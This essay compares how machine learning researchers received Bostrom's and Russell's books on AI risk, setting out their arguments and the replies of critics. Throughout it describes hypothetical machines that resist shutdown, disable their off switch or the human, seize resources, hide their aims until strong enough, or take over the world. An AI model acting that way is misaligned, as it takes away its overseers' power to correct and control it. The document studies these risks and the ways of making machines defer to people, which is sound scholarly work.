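# Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom as messengers of AI risk to machine learning researchers

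## The two authors, their books and the question

Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell wrote two of the best-known books on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, followed in 2019 with *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Both warn that people may one day build machines more capable than themselves and then fail to control them.

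The warning concerns machine learning (ML) researchers more directly than most readers, because they are the people most likely to build such machines. Here, an ML researcher is someone who publishes research on systems that learn from data. Surveys usually find such people by sampling those who have published papers at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Many prominent AI researchers were unenthusiastic about Bostrom's book. Russell brought them a related warning as coauthor of the standard textbook on their subject. Finding out whether they were more receptive to him, and whether that was because of his name or the way he made his case, would help explain how a technical field comes to take an unwelcome warning seriously.

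### The philosopher and the textbook author

Bostrom, a Swede born in 1973, studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience before taking a doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000. *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile (Khatchadourian, 2015), traces his interest in AI to the internet discussion groups of the 1990s. There he became involved with the transhumanists, who hope that technology will radically extend human life and ability, and he soon co-founded an association for them. In 2005 he set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which he directed until it closed in 2024.

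Two terms that recur in this debate owe much to Bostrom. He introduced "existential risk" in a 2002 paper to mean a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "Superintelligence", the subject of his 2014 book, means a system that far exceeds human ability in practically every field. The book began as the AI chapter of a broader work on existential risks, including bioengineering and nanotechnology, and the chapter grew until he moved it into its own file. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it. Bostrom knew that the subject had a poor reputation among academics. He told Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied it and that serious people stayed away for fear of being mistaken for cranks.

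Russell, born in Portsmouth in 1962, studied physics at Oxford, finished a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986 and has taught at Berkeley ever since. His research covers machine learning, probabilistic reasoning, planning and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what someone wants by watching what they do. In 1995 he shared the Computers and Thought Award, the main international prize for young AI researchers. Most students of AI, though, know his name from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. According to Munk Debates' *Stuart Russell*, a speaker's biography, 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it. CERN's *Russell, Stuart* gives slightly lower figures, 1,400 universities in 128 countries, and adds that the book is available in 14 languages. Such figures probably come from a list of adopting schools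 on the textbook's own website. Even if the true numbers are much lower, a large share of the people who have studied AI at a university have seen Russell's name on a reading list, though that doesn't mean they would defer to him about the future.

In this report, an insider is someone the audience counts as a member of its own field. Russell is clearly an insider in AI as a whole. His status is less clear among deep learning researchers, who train large neural networks and whose methods took over much of the field after 2012, because some of them placed him in an older tradition that their own work had overtaken. A profile in the NZ Herald from around the time *Human Compatible* came out called Russell an insider "with an outsider's perspective", because most computer scientists scoffed at the idea that worried him.

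### From the Beijing panel to *Human Compatible*

Russell was raising the question with other AI researchers almost a year before Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and six years before his own book. In August 2013 he organised and chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Beijing. One of the panellists, Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, wrote it up the same month. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, lists the other speakers as Henry Kautz, a former president of the field's main professional association; Sebastian Thrun, who developed Google's driverless car; and Anders Sandberg, of Bostrom's institute. Each had ten minutes at most, which left about 45 for discussion.

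Russell urged the audience to organise as biologists had over biological weapons, and to do better than physicists had. Thrun was extremely optimistic. The panellists argued over whether humanity ever faces existential threats, and Bryson remembered the exchange as "intense but cordial". They had wondered whether anyone would come on a Friday afternoon, after the last contributed talks, but the hall was full, and fuller than for many of the plenary sessions. This is one speaker's recollection of one general AI conference, so it is weak evidence about ML researchers in particular. It does show that a respectable conference hosted a discussion of the subject before Bostrom's book came out.

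In the spring of 2014, Russell co-wrote a short newspaper article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014) was prompted by a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine, and it discussed the real possibility of one. A version appeared in the *Independent* on 1 May. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside four non-profit institutes, including Bostrom's.

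*Superintelligence* appeared in Britain that July and in the United States in September. In November, Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers comment on one another's essays, published a talk by the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that the algorithms were useful and that the harm came from a quasi-religious mythology around them. The site's editor, John Brockman, invited replies and named Bostrom's book in the introduction as one of the things informing the conversation.

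"Of Myths and Moonshine", Russell's reply, recounts a story from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed the hope of getting power from it as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell concluded that the discovery that makes something possible can come just hours after an expert calls it impossible. He granted that this proves nothing about AI, but claimed that a convincing argument is enough to justify precautions, without proof of catastrophe.

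Russell gave a public lecture in Cambridge in 2015. In the announcement, which Krakovna (2015) reproduces in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, he acknowledged that some in mainstream AI dismissed the concern, and he called for "a fundamental reorientation of the field". His slides survive under the lecture's title, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, and already outline much of his later book. In them, he describes the trouble with better AI as a machine that is extremely good at achieving something other than what people really want. Researchers now use "the alignment problem" for the task of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. Russell also sets out a research programme built on inverse reinforcement learning and argues that work on control should be as ordinary a part of AI as containment is of fusion research. He did not want colleagues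 to treat this work as a matter of ethics. Bryson had noticed the same reluctance in Beijing, where Russell resisted "AI ethics" as a name for the panel's topic.

In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley with colleagues including Pieter Abbeel, a prominent researcher on robots that learn. Russell published *Human Compatible* in October 2019, six years after the Beijing panel.

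This chronology complicates the contrast between the two men. Researchers who opened *Human Compatible* may already have heard its main point from Russell several times, so the response to the book is only part of the response to him. Bostrom and Russell also never worked as separate messengers. A member of Bostrom's staff spoke on Russell's panel, and Russell's newspaper article named Bostrom's institute. According to a university announcement (Moss, 2014), Russell, Hawking and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Bostrom also advised the centre.

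The early dates are also useful because they show that Russell and Bostrom reached the field at roughly the same time. Comparing how researchers treated them in 2014 would avoid the effect of the five years of AI progress between their books. The comparison would still be rough, since Russell's most widely seen early statement listed Hawking's name first.

### What counts as a reception

"Reception" can mean at least four things, and a book may do well on one and badly on another.

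The most basic way for an author to reach researchers is to be read. Bestseller lists record sales to the public and are little evidence of who in an ML laboratory finished a book. After the Edge exchange, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked on AI risk for years, complained that some participants were answering arguments that Bostrom does not make. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) suggested that they probably had not had time to read *Superintelligence*. MIRI was an interested party and was guessing, but the book had been out for only a few months, and people do comment on famous books they have not read. A hostile remark about Bostrom from 2014 or 2015 may therefore be a response to headlines about him.

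Researchers can treat an argument with respect without agreeing with it. They show respect when they answer the argument instead of making a joke of it, and when a student can raise the subject without embarrassment. Some years before either book, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, brought researchers together at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term consequences of their work. Bart Selman, one of the organisers, described the mood to Khatchadourian as interest combined with a conviction that "it's not going to happen". The Beijing panel looks similar, since the hall was full and the disagreement was cordial.

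A researcher can accept one step of the case for AI risk and reject the next. One may agree that a badly specified goal is dangerous in a very capable machine but think such machines are centuries away. Another may expect them soon but trust engineers to fix the problem as it comes up. So survey questions about the probability of human extinction measure something different from questions about whether the alignment problem is important.

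The last sense is changed research, meaning new papers, new hires and doctoral students who pick a different topic. Russell asked for this when he called for a reorientation of the field. It need not follow from agreement, since plenty of people think a problem is serious and work on something else. People also change their research without being persuaded of the risk. Russell points out in his slides that even machines of modest intelligence need some grasp of human values to work around people, so an engineer could take up value learning for household robots without ever thinking about extinction.

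### Why the comparison is hard to read

Even if researchers received *Human Compatible* better than *Superintelligence* in any of these senses, comparing the books would not show why, because they differ in too many ways at once.

The question is interesting because the two books have different authors. Their arguments and tone also differ, though their conclusions overlap. Khatchadourian found *Superintelligence* analytical and often lucid, with moments of "messianic urgency" and passages too speculative to take seriously. Bostrom likens humanity in the book to small children playing with a bomb. Newspaper reviewers of *Human Compatible* tended to remark on its dry humour.

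Russell also offered more of a remedy. Bostrom discusses ways of controlling a superintelligence at length, but journalists tended to treat his book as a warning. The Gulf News, for example, grouped it with Tegmark's *Life 3.0* as an account of the danger and credited Russell with starting on the solutions. Researchers may well prefer a book that offers a problem they can work on, regardless of who wrote it or how technical its case for the danger is.

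The books also came out five years apart. To impress readers with recent progress in 2014, Hawking and his co-authors pointed to self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. A year later Khatchadourian wrote that AI systems were barely able to guide robots to open doors. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, and in February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. Russell's readers had seen all of this, as well as five years of argument about Bostrom, so *Superintelligence* may already have made the topic familiar or tiresome to them by the time they picked up the second book.

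Statisticians call this confounding: several possible causes change together, so the outcome alone cannot show which of them produced it. A messenger effect is a change in how people receive an argument that comes from who makes it, with the argument held fixed. A framing effect is a change that comes from how the argument is put, with the author held fixed. To isolate a messenger effect, one could give the same pages to two groups of researchers, with Bostrom's name on one set and Russell's on the other. To isolate a framing effect, one could keep the same name on both sets and vary how the pages put the argument. The two books differed in both author and framing. The two effects are hard to separate even in principle in a real career, since Russell could put the problem in terms of inverse reinforcement learning partly because he had helped to develop it.

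There are three possible explanations for any difference in how ML researchers received Russell and Bostrom. The first is that they were more receptive to Russell because he was a senior member of their own field. The second is that the technical framing turned a philosopher's worry into a problem that researchers could recognise and work on. The third is that neither the author nor the framing mattered much, and opinion moved mainly because AI systems improved.

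## What each book argues and where the arguments differ

Bostrom and Russell share a warning but argue for it in partly different ways. Technical framing can explain why researchers received them differently only if they argued for much the same thing in different terms. If Russell made a smaller claim, researchers may have found it easier to accept for that reason alone.

### Bostrom's argument

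Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) has six premises, and a reader can reject any one of them while accepting the rest. The first is that people will eventually find a way to create a superintelligence. Bostrom considers several paths: AI, emulating a human brain on a computer, genetic enhancement, links between brains and computers, and large networks of people and machines. He thinks AI is the most plausible. Brundage (2015) explains in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, that Bostrom expects digital minds to have enormous advantages over biological ones because people can copy them, edit them and add to their memory. Bostrom gives no date for superintelligence, but in 2014 he took expert opinion to mean that human-level machines had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and that they might arrive much sooner or much later. In the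 book's opening chapter, he also declines to base his case on charts of exponential growth.

The second premise concerns speed. Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human ability to superintelligence the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine that outdid people at every such task could therefore design still better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom expresses the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

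rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence rises in a straight line while programmers supply a steady effort. Bostrom calls the point where the system itself starts to supply most of the effort the crossover. If the system's effort then grows in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially, or faster still if recalcitrance falls. Bostrom concedes that a slow takeoff is possible but thinks an explosive one more likely. Nobody knows how to measure either optimisation power or recalcitrance, so the formula can't be used to tell which takeoff is more likely. Brundage cites the researcher Katja Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between a technology's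 funding, a rough proxy for effort, and how fast it then progresses.

The faster the takeoff, the harder it is for rivals to catch up. A project with a six-month lead would finish a week-long takeoff before the runner-up had begun, but the same lead would make little difference in a takeoff of thirty years. Bostrom's third premise is that the leader might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which the EA Forum's entry on the term defines as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage also cites, doubts that any one project could get so far ahead. Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, which relies on many separate modules, so there is no single place to improve it.

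None of this implies that the winning machine would do harm. Bostrom's fourth premise, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This contradicts what many people assume, that a mind much cleverer than ours would also be wiser. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), the paper behind this part of the book, he imagines an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely strange goals are, though Bostrom adds that an AI with a simple goal like this would be easier to build than one with human values.

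The fifth premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Bostrom lists five such means. An agent with a goal for the future has a reason to survive, and a reason to keep its present goals, since it will not pursue them later if it has replaced them. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would also help with almost any goal. Even a modest goal may not limit the resources an agent uses. A machine built to make 32 paperclips could finish them and then keep using resources to recheck its count, as long as it had no better use for those resources.

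Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that an agent with access to good advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own, and that one with equally powerful competitors may find expansion not worthwhile. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. The second claim does not simply follow from the first. A stolen million would advance most people's plans, yet few people rob banks, because the risks and their other values count against it.

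The last premise is that control is hard. Brundage repeats an example from Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, in which a machine told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Bostrom examines many remedies, including an "oracle" that only answers questions, and finds most of the intuitively appealing ones surprisingly dangerous. Early good behaviour would prove little, because a machine built to calculate the digits of pi might cooperate with people while that yielded more digits, then destroy them once it expected that doing so would yield more.

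### Russell's argument

Russell starts from ordinary engineering practice, in which people build machines to optimise a fixed objective that they supply. He calls this the standard model of AI. In slides from 2019, he gives the matching definition of intelligence, under which a machine is more intelligent the more likely its actions are to achieve its objectives. He points out that control theory, economics, operations research and statistics work in the same way. He proposes aiming instead for beneficial machines, meaning machines whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives.

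The King Midas problem is the gap between machines' objectives and ours. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he got exactly what he asked for. In an example from Russell's textbook, a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot's best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, adapted from *Human Compatible*, Russell also argues that social media algorithms learned to maximise clicks by manipulating what users prefer. On this account, better AI makes the problem more serious, because a more capable machine pursues the wrong objective more effectively.

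Russell shares two of his premises with Bostrom. He quotes the orthogonality thesis from *Superintelligence* and says that engineers who work within the standard model take it for granted. Making a self-driving car a better driver, for example, will not lead it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell replies that it might understand them, but its objective would give it no reason to care. He also accepts instrumental convergence, and says that a machine will acquire self-preservation and the pursuit of resources as subgoals of whatever objective people give it.

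In *Human Compatible*, Russell's remedy is three principles, intended as guidance for developers rather than as code. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. The uncertainty is deliberate, because people can't necessarily put their values into words, and so, as Russell argues in a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a machine with a duty to serve those values is bound to be unsure of them.

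Russell and three Berkeley colleagues had already put much of this into mathematics. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows what those are. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot learns what a person wants by watching them, but the method leaves open what the robot should do with that knowledge. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should not start wanting coffee itself. Watching is also a slow way to learn, because a person who makes coffee efficiently has no reason to show where the spare supplies are. The cooperative game gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn actively.

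In one of their examples, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51, and the robot begins by treating every split of a total value of 1 between the two as equally likely. If the human ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she favours staples, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that can interpret the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50.

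The principles leave open whose preferences count when people disagree. Russell rejects a robot loyal only to its owner, because it would find countless legal ways to benefit the owner at everyone else's expense. In *Russell’s Human Compatible*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that if nearly everyone has such a robot, the robots will police one another.

### The coffee example

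Russell's best-known illustration of instrumental convergence is a robot that fetches coffee. In his 2020 slides, the robot reasons that it must fetch the coffee, that it can't do so if it's dead, and that it must therefore disable its off switch. In an online argument in September 2019, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces, he said that anyone could write the scenario down as a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical model of an agent choosing actions over time to collect reward. In this MDP, the robot's only reward comes from the coffee, a human may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human.

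Let the coffee be worth 1, let the human switch the robot off on the way with probability 0.01, and let disabling the human cost nothing. The robot has two options:

- Leave the human alone and fetch the coffee: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- Disable the human, then fetch the coffee: 1

The robot's best policy is to disable the human, even if it has no fear of death or desire for power. This holds even if the risk is only one in a million, because the comparison would still be 1 against 0.999999.

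Now suppose the designer subtracts a penalty *c* for disabling the human. That option is then worth 1 − *c*, which beats 0.99 only if *c* is below 0.01. In general, the robot disables the human when the probability of interference times the value of the task exceeds the penalty, so a large penalty gives the designer a wide margin of safety. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made a similar reply in the same debate, and he is right within this example.

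Russell answers that nobody can list in advance everything that needs a penalty. A penalty for disabling the human does not stop the robot from locking the kitchen door, hiding the switch or tricking the human into leaving the house. If any of these removes the risk without reducing the robot's reward, it is worth 1, and the robot prefers it to an option worth 0.99. The designer can add a penalty for each one, but a more capable machine will have more options, including some the designer never thought of. Russell therefore sees no hope of working out the right value function beforehand and installing it. He compares the omissions to what economists call externalities, which are harms to things the objective leaves out.

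The MDP proves that a machine can have a reason to disable people without anyone giving it a hostile goal. It does not show how often that would happen, and the result depends on the assumption that disabling the human carries no penalty. In *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, TurnTrout says the participants should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, given the environment and the range of objectives the machine might have.

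### The off-switch game

The coffee robot disables the human because it is certain that nothing but coffee matters. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), another paper that Russell co-wrote, examines a robot that wants to do what is best for the human but does not know how much a possible action is worth to her. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch.

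Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. A rational human will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so the options are worth:

- Act immediately: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Switch itself off: 0
- Defer to the human: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring gains 4 over the best alternative, which is exactly the expected loss (0.2 × 20) that the human prevents.

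The gain from deferring disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value. If it knows the action is worth +10, it gets 10 whether it acts or defers. If it knows the action is worth −20, it gets 0 whether it defers or switches itself off. The gain also disappears if the robot replaces its range of beliefs with their average of 4 and treats that as certain. An agent in an ordinary MDP can safely use the average because it cannot learn more about its reward. Here the human's decision carries information about the reward, which the robot ignores if it relies on the average.

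Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, deferring to a rational human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good or might be bad. The proof parallels a standard theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Bostrom had used that theorem in a footnote to his 2012 paper, citing Russell's textbook, to support the claim that intelligent agents would tend to seek information. In the off-switch game, the theorem gives the robot a reason to leave a human in charge.

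One objection is that real humans are not rational and sometimes press the wrong button. Suppose the human errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, or 8 − 12*e*. This is more than 4, the value of acting without deferring, as long as *e* is below one third, so the uncertain robot does better by deferring even to a human who errs fairly often. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 does worse by deferring if the human errs at all, because deferring is then worth only 10 × (1 − *e*).

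Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept the objection and reply that deference should depend on both the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. They say it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone to show the child an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the child does not know when to stop it. For other cases, they model a human who makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, and find that deferring is still best when the robot is uncertain enough and the human reliable enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when the human is boundedly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

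With this reply, the idea survives but no longer comes with a simple guarantee, because someone has to give the robot enough uncertainty that it isn't hard to correct, but not so much that it is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find that making a robot willing to wait loses more value when it has more actions to choose from, which suggests that oversight gets harder as decisions become more complex.

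Another difficulty is that the robot has reason to defer only while the human knows something it does not. In the model, the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the human's preferences. The paper acknowledges that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, then decide for itself. The blogger TurnTrout, who had spent two summers at Russell's Berkeley centre, raised a similar worry about the book: a machine that had learned all it could by watching people would have no reason to let them correct it. That may be harmless if the machine has learned their preferences correctly, but if it has misunderstood their mistakes, it will be confident about preferences they don't have.

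The machine also can't learn a preference it never considered possible. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Human Compatible* repeats Russell's example of someone who values a paperclip at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A robot will never discover the difference if it hasn't considered that the value might depend on the day, but if it considers every possible distinction, it will never learn anything general. Russell concedes that no working machine solves this kind of problem.

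### Is Russell's claim weaker?

Most of the premises that carry the two arguments are common to both.

| | Premise or proposal | How the authors use it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Machines can become far more capable than people | Neither gives a firm date |
| Shared | Goals are independent of intelligence | Bostrom argues for it; Russell treats it as a given of the standard model |
| Shared | Instrumental convergence | Bostrom says many agents are likely to show it; Russell states it flatly for machines with fixed objectives |
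| Shared | People cannot fully specify what they want | Bostrom's control problem; Russell's King Midas problem |
| Only Bostrom needs | A takeoff too quick for rivals to catch up | Russell mentions an intelligence explosion only as a possibility |
| Only Bostrom needs | A decisive strategic advantage for one project | Russell pictures many machines in everyday use |
| Only Russell offers | A diagnosis of the fault as the standard model | He asks the field to stop building machines with fixed objectives |
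| Only Russell offers | A formal model of machines that defer to people | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game |

Bostrom's main scenario, in which a single system takes over the world, depends on the two premises about speed and rivals. Someone who rejects those premises can still accept his warning that a powerful machine with the wrong goal is dangerous. Bostrom also discusses solutions, but Brundage found none of the better ones detailed enough to implement soon.

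Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, wrote that Russell is arguing for "a much weaker proposition" than Bostrom, one that doesn't involve a very fast takeoff or swarms of nanobots. He summarized Russell as arguing only that AI will eventually become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that maybe we should worry about this. The summary fairly reflects how little Russell assumes about how fast this will happen. In passages that Hanson quotes from the book, Russell puts superintelligence about eighty years away, says this is more conservative than the typical AI researcher's estimate, and expects to need several major breakthroughs first.

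On other points Russell's claims are as strong as Bostrom's or stronger. A sceptic can ask why people would not notice a machine's bad behaviour and fix it. Bostrom can answer that a fast takeoff would leave them no time. Russell needs an answer that also works for a slow takeoff, which is that the machine would stop them. He therefore relies more on instrumental convergence, and he states it with fewer qualifications. Bostrom's thesis is that many agents are "likely" to pursue certain means, while Russell writes that as machines built on the standard model become more intelligent, "they will resist attempts to switch them off", and that they will acquire any resources that serve their objective.

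Russell also asks more of the people who build AI. Hanson noted that Russell sometimes seems to want only a few bright people to look into the problem, but that across the book he tells researchers in AI and neighbouring fields to stop optimising fixed objectives, which is how nearly all their systems work. Hanson thought the case for such a large change was far too weak. Engineers have usually waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how it might fail, and he compared Russell's warning to someone in the year 1500 warning about nuclear weapons.

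## How ML researchers received Superintelligence

Working researchers raised many objections to *Superintelligence*, and those who wrote at length mostly disputed Bostrom's claims. Some critics objected to his profession or motives. Others objected to the book's style, such as its speculation, loose jargon or lack of data, or to a premise or step in its argument. Only the objections to Bostrom himself would clearly have disappeared if Russell had written the same book.

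Few ML researchers reviewed the book in detail. Several of its best-known critics worked in other parts of AI, so their reactions are only a rough guide to opinion within ML.

### Disputes over intelligence, prediction and goals

Neil Lawrence, then a professor of machine learning at the University of Sheffield, reviewed *Superintelligence* in detail on his blog in May 2016. He complained that Bostrom defines superintelligence as outperforming people in every kind of intelligence but never defines intelligence itself. He thought this let Bostrom combine whichever aspects of intelligence made a scenario most frightening. Lawrence defined intelligence as the use of information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task.

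Lawrence also doubted that a machine could outdo people at everything at once, because some abilities may come at the expense of others. By his rough figures, a human brain performs a thousand trillion operations a second but can communicate only about 100 bits a second, a ratio of ten trillion to one. For an ordinary computer, the ratio is about ten to one. Lawrence suspected that emotional intelligence might result from this limit on communication. If so, a machine without the limit might never match people's emotional intelligence.

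Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who studies commonsense reasoning, had raised a related problem soon after the book came out. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), he called the first three chapters the best survey of the routes to superintelligence he had seen, but he thought the fast takeoff depended on treating intelligence as a single quantity that could grow almost without limit. Rob Bensinger replied in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* in February 2015 that Bostrom presents the single quantity as a simplification, and that the argument requires only a machine that gets better at programming, uses that skill to improve itself further, and gains other useful abilities along the way. This deals with the measurement problem but leaves open whether such improvements would speed up or keep stalling.

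Davis also questioned whether more intelligence would bring much more power. He pointed out that an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice. He wrote that a machine ten times as fast as another only saves time, since the slower one can do the same work if people are willing to wait. Bensinger answered that saving time is the worry. A machine thinking a million times faster than a person could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour, though he admitted that a discovery requiring a new particle accelerator would still have to wait for it to be built.

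Lawrence expected limits for a different reason. He argued that forecasts of a complicated society get worse the further ahead they go, and that each improvement takes exponentially more computation, so extra speed soon stops helping. He compared the intelligence explosion to the history of machine tools, which people used to make more precise tools until they reached physical limits. But he agreed with Bostrom that the limit on intelligence is probably far above the human level. If Lawrence is right, a superintelligence would be less godlike, but people still might not be able to control it.

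Lawrence thought it a serious failing that Bostrom hardly mentions uncertainty, which gives the impression that a superintelligence would act with complete confidence. The one exception he remembered was the paperclip machine that keeps rechecking its count. Lawrence objected that an intelligent agent in doubt will often wait. He was describing how a well-designed system should behave, and he is right when acting means giving up something the agent cares about. But Bostrom's machine is an example of how a badly designed system might behave. It has no better use for its resources, so it loses nothing by checking again.

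Lawrence suggested that some of Bostrom's views on goals came from a lack of experience deploying systems. Most ML systems have an objective function, the quantity that training optimizes, but in Lawrence's view these functions worked only for simple jobs such as classification. A reward in reinforcement learning is closer to Bostrom's "final goal", but it too tends to be specific to a task. Even the simplest human balances conflicting goals, so he thought a machine with one crude goal would be worse than people at something important, and therefore not a superintelligence. He called such a machine a "savant idiot". Bostrom's own definition partly supports the objection, because it requires a superintelligence to exceed people in "general wisdom and social skills".

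Davis reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be a master manipulator, and Davis pointed out that it would need to understand human morality to manipulate people well. He could not see why it would then be hard to make the machine follow that morality. He proposed choosing a set of admirable dead people and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They had to be dead so that the machine could not manipulate their preferences.

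Bensinger replied, much as Russell later answered Brooks, that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it. He added that programmers would have to put words like "preference" into code before the machine was clever enough to help. His first argument answers Davis and weakens the "savant idiot" objection, since a machine could have great social skill without caring about people. But Lawrence's point about objective functions still stands, because it is about what engineers actually build. Ben Goertzel, who works on artificial general intelligence, made much the same point in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015). He thought Bostrom had mistaken the dangers of machines that maximise a reward for dangers of AI in general.

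Lawrence thought the book's most ironic omission was data. He attributed the recent successes of neural networks to more computing power and more data, much of it from people's private lives. He argued that machines could already use this data to predict people's behaviour without being especially intelligent, and that governments could influence AI's direction by reforming the rules on data. Lawrence also thought Bostrom was inconsistent in taking brain emulation seriously while dismissing links between brains and computers as too difficult. He argued that anyone who understood the brain well enough to copy it would already have learned to connect machines to it, if only to help patients with spinal injuries.

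Both critics thought AI could do harm. Lawrence feared its immediate effects on society. Davis thought it would be easy to build an off switch that the machine could not reach, but he did not object to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, a stronger measure than many people who worried about AI were asking for at the time.

### Speculation and the demand for data

In February 2016 Bostrom spoke at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Phoenix, mostly to computer scientists. Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher at Duke University, wrote in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2016) that no speaker in recent memory had been more controversial. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom undeserved credibility. Others called for open-mindedness, though Conitzer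 saw none of them endorse Bostrom's ideas. He assumed most researchers shrugged and went back to work.

On a panel after the talk, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got a laugh by calling the talk blissfully devoid of data, but quickly acknowledged that this was inherent in the problem. Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion and asked what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was as if everyone had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by talking about how people might abuse it. Conitzer thought this an excellent point, but added that by the same reasoning, researchers must also be missing some real risks.

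Conitzer thought researchers were cool toward *Superintelligence* because of their field's history. Early AI researchers promised too much, their programs failed outside the laboratory, and funders repeatedly lost patience. Those who stayed in the field learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. Many people in machine learning stopped calling themselves AI researchers and worked on narrower problems whose solutions their peers could check. On this account, ML researchers would have been wary of anyone who speculated about the distant future, whatever that person's profession. Conitzer also noted that most AI and ML researchers had dismissed the work that led to deep learning until it produced results, so their own predictions deserved some caution.

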